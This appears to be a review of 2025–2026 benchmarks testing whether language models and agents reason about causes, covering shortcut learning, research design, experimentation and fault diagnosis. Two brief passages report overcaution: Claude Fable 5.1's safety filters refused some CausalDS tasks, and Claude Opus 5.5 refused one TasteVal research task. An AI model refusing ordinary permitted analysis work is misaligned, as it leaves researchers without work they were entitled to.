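Newer models still have trouble with open-ended questions. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six models 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on whether their causal steps were coherent and whether they covered the points on a prepared list. Its scores may have been biased towards GPT-5.5, which comes from the same model family.

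### Memorised facts and learned patterns

A benchmark built from published cause-effect pairs may test only whether a model has read about them. To address this, Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 from news that appeared after the training data of all four tested models ended, the latest in August 2023. A model that reasons from the background given in the question should do about as well on this news as on older material. All four models did worse on the new questions than on earlier benchmarks, whose source texts were probably in their training data.

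This fits the memorisation explanation, but the new questions also differ from the old ones in format and in how tempting the wrong answers are, and either difference could lower the score. If a model was trained on text from 2024 or later, its training data may include the same news, so a high score today would no longer show that it can handle unfamiliar material.

Some CLadder questions replace familiar variables with nonsense words, and others use stories that contradict common sense. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the nonsense-word questions and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, almost the same as on ordinary questions. It therefore does not need to recall real causal facts to do well on CLadder.

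It could still have learned how the program writes its questions. Clarke and colleagues found that many questions about the effect of a treatment need only a comparison of the first two probabilities in the text. This shortcut would pick the wrong treatment if applied to the overall success rates for kidney stones, but it is almost always right in CLadder. For questions about colliders, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". A random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees, scored 86.8% using features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain words.

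Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Many public repositories contain copies of CLadder data, so newer commercial models may have been trained on it.

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal calculation needs. Without the causal graph and background conditions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. When "hard" was deleted from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2 went from always answering correctly to almost always answering incorrectly.

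From this evidence, Clarke and colleagues conclude that the high scores most likely come from learned shortcuts. Some of their own results count against this. The collider rule is the simplest shortcut in CLadder, and the random forest applied it perfectly. GPT-5.5 got only 56.9% of those questions right without reasoning and 94.5% with it, which is hard to explain if it had already learned the rule. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. Scores above chance with missing numbers are also not that surprising, because a model can sometimes make a sensible guess from the numbers it has. For example, if 90% of treated patients recover and the figure for untreated patients is missing, it is reasonable to guess that the treatment helps.

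Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, where every commercial model scored about 50%, the level of chance. However, Dai and colleagues report 67.6% on the same benchmark for Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model than GPT-5.5. The same version of Olmo 3 also scored 50.4% in one study and 58.2% in the other. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may partly explain the near-chance scores.

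Dai and colleagues show how easily programs that generate causal questions produce shortcuts. When they sampled questions at random, a simpler calculation gave the same answer for 57.9% of those about interventions and counterfactuals. With no confounder, for example, the effect of a treatment is the difference between the recovery rates with and without it. The researchers rejected enough of these questions to reduce the share to 37.9%. Most questions in the resulting benchmark require a probability instead of a yes or no, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, scored 46.1%.

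Recalled facts can still be useful to a scientist. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that most studies combine well-known variables with new ones, so a model could fill in the known part of a graph from memory. But a model may not recall what it has read. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models to identify confounders in the Coronary Drug Project. Several published studies list the confounders that experts chose for this project, and text about those choices was in the models' training data. Even so, the models called those variables confounders only slightly more often than they did other variables. Their answers also changed with the order of the options.

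### Choosing a research design for real data

Data from a real study do not come with a complete causal graph. *CauSciBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the whole analysis, from choosing a method and variables to interpreting the result. Its more than 300 questions come from scientific publications, textbooks, well-known datasets and synthetic scenarios. All seven frontier models tested did worse on real datasets than on the others. Their main difficulty was choosing a method, and they often fell back on methods that measure only correlation. The decision tree in CAIS is meant to help with this choice.

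*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the research design separately from the estimate, because a wrong estimate alone does not show where an analysis failed. It has 174 questions about 139 real datasets, from 73 research papers and three textbooks. The model must name a strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and the exact quantity that the analysis estimates. It must then run the analysis and report an effect with a standard error.

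Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, an early-2026 model several releases behind the newest. It identified the right strategy for 81.0% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 37.9%. The table leaves out the benchmark's one randomised trial.

| Strategy | What the analyst compares | Questions | Right strategy | Whole design right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
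| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in a treated and an untreated group | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff that determines treatment | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | Cases that differ in a factor affecting the outcome only through the treatment | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| Conditional exogeneity | Treated and untreated cases with the same measured confounders | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |

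In one case, GPT-5.3 correctly chose difference-in-differences to estimate how gender quotas in parliaments affect public spending on health. Suppose that health spending's share of the budget rose by four percentage points in countries that introduced quotas and by two points elsewhere. The method attributes the extra two points to the quotas, assuming that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

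That assumption could fail if the countries with quotas were more democratic and democracies were increasing health spending anyway. If this accounted for one of the two extra points, the quotas would be responsible for only the other. The reference design therefore adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, including measures of democracy, aid, oil and trade. GPT-5.3 had the right strategy but adjusted for none of them, so its comparison mixed the effect of quotas with the effects of other differences between countries. Missing controls were the most common single error in the benchmark, with 42 cases.

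In another case, the model missed the strategy altogether. A study of whether growing up with sisters affects men's views on gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, because parents do not choose it but it changes the share of sisters in the family. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and the outcome but adjusted for measured variables instead of naming an instrument.

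The 37.9% figure probably understates the model's ability. For 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, it used the wrong technical name for the quantity it was estimating, which need not change the calculation. Another 24 failures come from one group of textbook questions about home visits to infants, where GPT-5.3 described an observational dataset as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" caused this error. The model may instead have recognised the original study, a randomised trial from which researchers later removed some of the treated children to create a test for causal methods. The benchmark also counts only one design per question as correct, although experts may defend several.

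The model's estimate fell within the reference analysis's confidence interval in 83.3% of cases, and the two analyses found clear effects in opposite directions in only two cases. The model chose a correct strategy least often for conditional exogeneity, but its median error was smallest there. A benchmark that checked only the final estimate would therefore have ranked conditional exogeneity as the model's strongest area.

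*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supplies no dataset and tests only how well a model plans a study. It draws on 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms and medical insurance. The model reads about the policy, its setting and the aim of the research, then proposes a strategy, variables, the assumptions the strategy needs and ways to test those assumptions. GPT-5.1, the best model in the study and now about a year old, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and chose the right statistical model in 49.3% of cases. STRIDES, a system that divides the work among seven specialised agents, improved overall scores by up to 25.1%.

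Shi and colleagues used AI agents to extract the reference designs from the papers, and four people with graduate training in economics and public policy reviewed them. As in CausalReasoningBenchmark, the score measures agreement with what the original researchers did, so a different but sound proposal could lose points.

### Calculating with code

Some of the models' errors come from misreading long tables, and code can help with this. Du and colleagues tested this with CausalPitfalls, the benchmark that includes the branded drinks. It covers 15 kinds of statistical trap, such as Simpson's paradox and adjusting for a collider, with five synthetic datasets for each. Ten models answered once from the raw data in the prompt and once after writing and running code.

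The best model, o4-mini, scored 40.7% when answering directly and 43.0% when using code. GPT-4.1 gained more from code, rising from 25.2% to 37.3%. Some smaller models did worse with code because their code often failed. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, but with one chance to fix its code it scored about as well as it had when answering directly.

o4-mini's average gain was small, but the effect of code varied widely between tasks. Code raised its score on confounding and selection problems from 41.4% to 62.0%, but its score on inferring causal structure fell from 37.0% to 26.7%. Across hint levels, it gained most on questions with no hints, where its score rose from 17.8% to 32.8%. These percentages reflect points awarded for each part of an explanation, not the share of answers that were correct, so a short but correct answer can score poorly. GPT-4o marked the answers,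 and its scores differed from those of three statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the available points.

Du and colleagues also gave the models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the process favoured men. Every model they tried got it wrong, either attributing the difference in success rates to gender or calling it a case of Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis found no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline. The newest models in the benchmark, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

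### Recognising when the data cannot answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose developers released successors in November 2026. Its software samples a causal graph, generates data from it and uses a language model to write a matching story. An agent receives the story and the data and can run code, but has no internet access. Often, the data contain several noisy measurements of an important variable instead of the variable itself. Because the software can produce new tests, a model cannot memorise the answers, although it could still learn patterns in how the software builds the tests.

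In one example, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, since it affects erosion only through irrigation. Even so, the graph and data do not determine irrigation's average effect on erosion across all farms without a further assumption, such as that irrigation causes the same extra erosion on every farm. When the data do not determine an effect, the correct response is to abstain. The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was to claim that the data determined an effect when they did not, usually because there was an instrument.

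Leban and colleagues ran each of twelve agents three times on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. The table gives results for six of the agents. The first two columns show how often an agent was right in all three runs on tasks with a definite right answer, including those where it should abstain. The last column shows the typical size of its numerical errors relative to the scale of the quantity.

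| Agent's model | Realistic exam, right in all three runs | Hard exam, right in all three runs | Hard exam, median numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.1% | 86.6% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.8% | 81.4% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.7% | 81.4% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 64.7% | 68.0% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.6% | 63.9% | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41.2% | 32.0% | 1.022 |

Claude Fable 5.1 did worse on the realistic exam partly because its safety filters refused some tasks. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues left out scenes that had triggered a refusal in an earlier trial. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable at deciding what the data could show, but it came only fourth overall on the hard exam because its uncertainty intervals were poor.

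Every model worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. These high scores are limited evidence of how the models would do in real research, because the stories state which variables affect which, including those that nobody measured. An analyst of the gender-quota data has to decide this from knowledge of politics. The models differed much more in judging whether the graph and data were enough to answer the question. Some answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. When existing data can't answer a question, a scientist might run an experiment. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how agents gather such evidence.

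All twelve agents were weakest at quantifying uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect about 95% of the time, but the agents' intervals did so less often on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow.

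## Can AI agents find causes by running experiments?

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI agents can answer causal questions by experimenting, and they share a basic design. A hidden structural causal model (SCM) generates all the data. The agent can observe the system running as usual or intervene on one or more variables, and each observation or intervention uses part of a fixed budget. The agent then submits an answer, such as a prediction, a list of causes or a recommended change.

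The evaluator has the full structural causal model (SCM), so software can compute the correct answer and the outcome of any experiment, including those the agent never tried. The agent gets its experimental results from the simulator, whereas in A-CBO the language model had to answer its own questions. Designers usually give the variables meaningless names or assign their causal roles at random, so the agent can't answer from memory.

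### Predicting a crystal's frequency

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a synthetic laboratory with two crystals that follow the same structural causal model (SCM), which links properties such as temperature, radiation and conductivity to each other and to the crystal's resonance frequency. The agent starts with a few earlier measurements. It can then adjust one property at a time on the first crystal and measure what changes. It must then predict the frequency of the second crystal, whose other properties it can see. At every step, the agent records a hypothesis about which variables affect which, and an equation for the frequency.

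CausaLab scores the prediction and the graph separately. The score for the graph is F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of the true arrows that it found). GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, a model from December 2025, got these results on graphs with six variables:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
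|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 earlier measurements | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 earlier measurements and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often predict correctly without having discovered the correct mechanism. But the task creates part of this gap. With measurements alone, every arrow that GPT-5.2 listed was correct, and it found all the direct causes of the frequency. It left out most of the arrows between the other properties, but it did not need them to predict the frequency, because it could put the second crystal's values for those properties into its equation. Leaving out those arrows may have been reasonable, since observations are often not enough to determine which way an arrow points. The missing arrows would matter for predicting how heating a crystal would change its frequency,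 because heating might also change its conductivity.

Agents also tended to stop too early. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from 2025, left about half of its interventions unused whether it succeeded or failed. Its failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data it had already collected. Having the agent check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. The gain was six graphs out of 50, with one run on each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

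### Designing drones from misleading records

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents early evidence that is deliberately misleading. An agent designs a drone by choosing how much protection to give each of seven parts. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits a final design and a short report explaining it. The simulator flies 1,000 drones with this design and records how many survive.

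In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, but the agent sees the damage only on drones that return. Suppose that storms break the antennas of 50 out of 100 drones, and that 80% of these drones return, compared with 40% of the others. Then 40 drones return with broken antennas and 20 with working ones. An agent that looks only at these drones might decide to strengthen the antenna, which would make the drones easier to find. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected, according to *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the project.

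The other family contains a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference is stronger at low altitude and makes drones fail more often there, but agents may see only the link between altitude and failure and upgrade the engine. MBZUAI compares this to William Farr's work on cholera in 1850s London. Farr found that death rates fell with elevation and concluded that altitude was protective, but the cause was contaminated water lower down.

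Among 30 agents, the one using Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%. The unchanged starting design reaches 49.0%, and the best possible designs reach 78–85%, depending on the scenario. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. None of the models is newer than mid-2026.

Three language models also judged the reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. These judgements are less reliable than the survival rates, because the judges agreed only moderately about causal reasoning. Good designs and good explanations were somewhat related. In the antenna scenarios, the average score for one causal criterion rose from 0.05 in the worst sessions to 0.42 in the best. In the altitude scenarios, only two sessions came close to the best possible design, and neither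 earned any credit for causal reasoning.

The designs are further evidence that agents often did not understand their own results. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, an agent tried a low level of antenna protection, which was correct, and then submitted a much higher one. Some agents did better because the software initially leaked the scenario's name. In sessions where an agent picked up the name, survival averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than without the leak. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

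### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more practical problem. In ACED-REPAIR, a system such as a greenhouse, a battery factory or a hospital ward is performing worse than it used to. The agent can run up to 15 experiments to find out why before it recommends a fix. It can measure about 26 signals and change about 25 controls. Some controls act on the cause, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or have no effect. In each experiment, the agent either measures 400 units as they are or tries new settings on a fresh batch of 400. It sees a reported outcome but never the true objective, and in some systems the two differ.

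Each system has one of nine causal structures. In each structure, a different kind of fix can look right from correlations to an agent that hasn't tested it, but does not work. The last three columns show how often the recommended fix worked. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems with each structure, while the two GPT models attempted six systems with each structure, three times each.

| Structure | Why an untested fix fails | What works | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
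|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal moves with the output only because of a common cause | Changing the setting further upstream | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units in a systematic way | Comparing interventions instead | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | Moving the control the other way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
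| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one control affects it | Finding that control and the right level | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | A control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Too little and too much are both bad | Testing levels on both sides of the best one | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Fixing both | 2% | 6% | 0% |
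| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Changing both together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | Treating by group and fixing a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The benefit score B is the share of the best fix's improvement that the agent's fix achieves:

B = (result of the agent's fix − result of doing nothing) / (result of the best fix − result of doing nothing)

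A negative B counts as zero, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best level is 25.6. Correcting it raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If an agent chose a level that gave 935 grams, B would be (935 − 690) / (1,040 − 690) = 0.70. The fix would recover most of the loss but still fail, because passing requires at least 1,005 grams.

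An answer is accepted only if the agent also explains the problem by naming a signal that indicates the hidden cause, listing the signals that merely correlate with the outcome, and stating whether each relevant control raises or lowers the true objective. On the 54 systems in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's 17%. Every open-weight model scored below 4%.

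Systems with two independent causes are hard partly because fixing one cause looks like success. If a nutrient shortage accounted for 150 of the 350 grams lost in the greenhouse and irrigation for the other 200, correcting the irrigation would visibly improve the yield, but B would be only 0.57. To find the shortage, the agent would have to keep investigating after the yield had improved. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. In three hidden-subtype systems, Claude Opus 5.5 found exactly the right rule for treating the two groups but missed the second cause each time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of 18 attempts (6%) on each of these two structures.

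The experiment records show that the agents tended to fail at different stages. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of systems but tried a working fix in only 50%. Its failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right level. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at the start, testing a relevant control on its own in only 59% of systems. Agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it.

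A simple program fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The program took one batch of measurements, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested the top three in both directions. It could not explain the mechanism well, and it never fixed a system with competing causes or hidden subtypes. But its success means that a working repair is weak evidence of sophisticated causal reasoning.

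Some of the failures come from the scaffold. An agent in ACED-REPAIR sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can run code on the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve, but its acceptance rate varied a lot anyway, from 43% to 22% to 31% in three runs on the same systems.

### When the question is already posed

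ACED-QUERY, the other half of the benchmark, gives the agent a specific question to answer. In one task, the agent had to find a change that would detect a disorder earlier without causing more false positives. One agent compared the available options and found that an expanded blood test would raise early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% with almost no change in false positives.

On ACED-QUERY's main set of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with its best scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a system in ACED-REPAIR, scored 90%. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, scored between 41% and 77% depending on the scaffold. A model's score on well-defined causal questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it can investigate a problem. But the comparison does not isolate the difficulty of choosing a question, because ACED-QUERY also differs from ACED-REPAIR in having no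 hidden causes and allowing only four turns.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills more carefully. Its agents must find the direct causes of an outcome. For example, if fertiliser makes plants taller and taller plants yield more, adding fertiliser will raise the yield even if it has no direct effect. To test for a direct effect, an experimenter has to vary the fertiliser while holding height fixed.

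Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it received data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments let those variables change. In another test, it was given the causal graph and asked to measure the effects, and it ran no properly controlled experiments in 15 attempts. Across 3,802 runs by 13 models on systems with linear equations, experimental design accounted for 94.4% of the errors whose source Liu and colleagues could identify. This figure may understate the models' difficulty with interpreting results, because an agent that never tests a variable has no result to misread.

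Current models can run controlled experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and found exactly the right causes in all 15 systems of one comparison. Written instructions led three other models to run them too, but they were right in only 40–87% of systems. The agents could measure every variable in all of these systems, so there were no hidden causes.

Interpreting the results can still be hard when there are many of them. In *ReplaySCM*, Batzoglou (2026) gave models the results of interventions and asked for a complete set of equations that would also predict the results of new interventions. Without tools, GPT-5.4 solved 29% of the problems that did not reveal the order of the variables, while two search programs solved 54% and 62%. The LUCA experiments also examine agents that misjudge a cause despite having the evidence.

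Standard algorithms can also be better than language models at choosing interventions. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) combined the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing the next intervention. This combination scored an F1 of 42.7 out of 100 for recovering the causal graph, compared with 31.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9 for GPT-5.4. Random graphs scored 23.6, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance.

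### Choosing experiments in AI research

The results are much more favourable in a field that language models know well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each expert or model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill mattered less. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

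The main measure is how much computing is needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

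The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt the tasks without the scoring method.

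### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than experts in TasteVal, but only 17% of its answers were accepted in ACED-REPAIR. One reason for the difference is that a TasteVal researcher gets a score after each attempt and can keep whatever raises it without knowing why it worked. ACED-REPAIR hides the true objective and requires the agent to explain the cause.

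Background knowledge also helps much more in TasteVal than in ACED-REPAIR. The successful TasteVal submissions mostly combined or adapted published methods, and none of those that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, from models or experts, introduced a fundamentally new component. ACED-REPAIR assigns causal roles at random, so knowing how greenhouses work may mislead the agent. Real research usually falls between the two, since existing knowledge narrows the search but may be wrong about the point in question.

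The scores also have different reference points. TasteVal compares models with people, while ACED and CausalGame compare them with the best possible answer and with simple programs. Nobody has measured how many of the same systems a human expert could repair and explain with 15 experiments, so it is hard to judge whether an acceptance rate of 43% is poor.

A test's rules can matter just as much. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents puzzles and simulated experiments that include the complete scoring rule, and it uses software to remove problems that the allowed experiments cannot settle. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the hard problems, compared with 32% in ACED-REPAIR. On investigations with eight or more linked stages, it solved 8 of 14, while a program with an ideal strategy solved 13. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, improved from 32 to 57 of the 84 hard problems when it could reason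 for longer, so a low score may partly reflect a limit on output length.

### How far synthetic worlds represent real science

Synthetic systems make exact scoring possible, but they are easier than real ones in several ways. They come with a list of the variables and controls, and setting a control usually does exactly what it should. CausaLab's graphs have at most seven variables, and ACED leaves out measurement error and changes over time. A biologist may not know which variables matter, and removing one gene may disturb others. However, assigning causal roles at random makes synthetic systems harder, because an agent cannot use the background knowledge that a scientist would have. A score on one of these benchmarks may therefore overstate or understate an agent's success rate in a laboratory.

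Designers also often make sure that the available experiments can answer the question, whereas in real research nobody has checked this in advance. For example, an agent that can measure only an object's acceleration can work out the ratio of force to mass but not either quantity separately, however often it repeats the measurement. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) presents an agent that uses its own model and data to check for this problem, then acts on the result.

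Agents also predict better than they explain on harder scientific problems. *EurekaBench* (2026), which uses research questions chosen with domain experts, found that agents were very good at improving predictive accuracy but often relied on assumptions they had not tested. On many problems, the mechanisms they proposed contradicted common sense.

Some evidence suggests that agents can avoid this mistake in a physical laboratory. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a team of agents that developed a theory and tested it with real measurements. The agent in charge rejected one proposed experiment because interpolation, which estimates a value from its neighbours, could have predicted the same results. A successful prediction would therefore not have favoured the theory over simple curve-fitting.

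## Why do agents misjudge a cause when they hold the evidence?

An agent can run the right experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion. In CausalGame, for example, some agents tried the correct level of antenna protection and then submitted a much higher one. To find out why, researchers have to know what the agent could have concluded from its results. They can work this out in a synthetic system whose workings they know completely.

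A team at the biotechnology company Relation Therapeutics built a simulator called LUCA, which Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) used in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* to test several explanations for wrong diagnoses one at a time.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

LUCA generates networks of 20 invented genes. The genes raise or lower each other's activity, and three outside signals also act on them. Together they determine three measurable traits, such as a stress index. Each network has one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is permanently on. The fault pushes at least one trait outside its healthy range.

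An agent can run up to 31 experiments. It can block genes, reduce or maximize their activity, or switch on signals, and it then reads the three traits. It must name the fault before it can test a repair, so it can't infer the diagnosis from a successful repair.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired all 20 systems of medium difficulty but scored only 55% and 35% for diagnosis. The other five language models also did better at repair than at diagnosis, although the difference was within the margin of error for the weakest model. GPT-4o scored 10% for repair, no better than the 15% for doing nothing. Doing nothing sometimes succeeds because random noise can move a nearly healthy trait back into range.

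A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because one gene can compensate for a fault in another. Suppose that gene A normally holds back gene B, and that B raises the stress index. If A is stuck low, B becomes too active and the index rises. Blocking B brings the index back down even though nothing is wrong with B, so an agent might conclude that B was stuck high. In this invented example, the healthy range is 0.40 to 0.60, and the two possible faults predict these readings:

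| Experiment | Stress index if A is stuck low | Stress index if B is stuck high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Block B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Block A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Boost A | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Boosting A is the only experiment that shows which gene is at fault. It overrides the fault if A is the stuck gene, but it has no effect if B stays high whatever A does. Blocking B is a good repair but doesn't identify the faulty gene. Blocking A could even mislead an agent, which might see no change and rule out A.

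*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the team's description of the simulator, includes a real case of this kind. After 21 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. It then blocked G012, which returned every trait to its healthy range, but the actual fault was G018 being stuck low.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Agents might misdiagnose faults because they explore too little, but the evidence is mixed. Models averaged between 7.4 experiments per session (GPT-4o) and 24.1 (Claude Opus 4.6), and those that ran more tended to diagnose better. Within each model, though, longer sessions had no advantage, with a correct diagnosis in 26% of sessions that had more experiments than the model's median and 29% of the others. This comparison is inconclusive because agents may run more experiments on harder systems, which would hide any benefit.

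Even a thorough search may not lead to a diagnosis. CausalSweep, a simple program, uses its whole budget to systematically block and boost genes. It is given the general equation for gene activity, but not which genes affect which. On the medium systems, it predicted the effects of new interventions with 93% accuracy but scored only 10% on diagnosis.

Rival faults that also fit the initial readings do not explain most of the agents' errors. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault and intervention in 60 systems of varying difficulty. In 14 systems, only the true fault fitted the initial readings. In 39 others, at least one rival also fitted, but experiments could rule out every rival. Only seven systems had a rival that no experiment could rule out. Agents were right about as often in the first group (31%) as in the second (30%).

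However, these simulations use the true network, which the agent does not know. The agent must also work out how the genes interact, so it may be unable to identify a fault that someone with the network could. Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that several networks can fit the same experimental results but predict different outcomes for new interventions.

The agents were only slightly better than chance at choosing informative experiments, but this probably does not explain most of their wrong diagnoses. Among the 43 systems with at least one rival that an experiment could rule out, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. Even at the random rate, an agent that runs 20 experiments is very likely to get a discriminating result. In 91% of sessions on these systems, the agent had at least one such result before it made its diagnosis,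 and it typically ran another 16 experiments after the first one, yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were right.

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the agents had the evidence but did not use it. The 91% figure probably overstates how much the agents could have known, because one discriminating result may rule out one rival and leave others. In one session, for instance, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault, but none was decisive. The agent still blamed G008 after 14 more experiments. It then ran a test that clearly contradicted this diagnosis, measuring 0.60 when a fault in G008 should have given 0.79, but it could no longer change its answer.

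Faults in signals are a clearer example. A signal that is permanently on can look like a gene that is stuck high. An agent can distinguish the two by switching on the suspected signal, since this changes nothing if the signal is already on. Gogleva and colleagues report that agents ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions with a faulty signal. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit for diagnosis, which was half credit for naming the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

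### Working out what each fault would predict

Gogleva and colleagues looked for the step where the reasoning fails by giving the models parts of recorded investigations. The easiest questions described two possible faults, the reading each would produce in one experiment, and the actual reading. All seven models chose the right fault at least 97% of the time. Most were also good at deciding whether to keep or change a working hypothesis, although DeepSeek V3 abandoned a correct one in about a quarter of cases.

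The models were much worse at recognising when a result could not settle the question. They did so in only 30–53% of cases where the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. They usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer to the result, treating noise as evidence.

In the harder tests, the models read the whole record of an investigation, typically 22 experiments. One version listed two possible faults and the readings each predicted for every experiment. Another listed only the two faults, and a third asked the model to name the fault without any suggestions. The table's last column shows how often each model had correctly diagnosed the same 43 systems when it ran its own experiments.

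| Model | Two faults and their predictions given | Only the two faults given | No faults suggested | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
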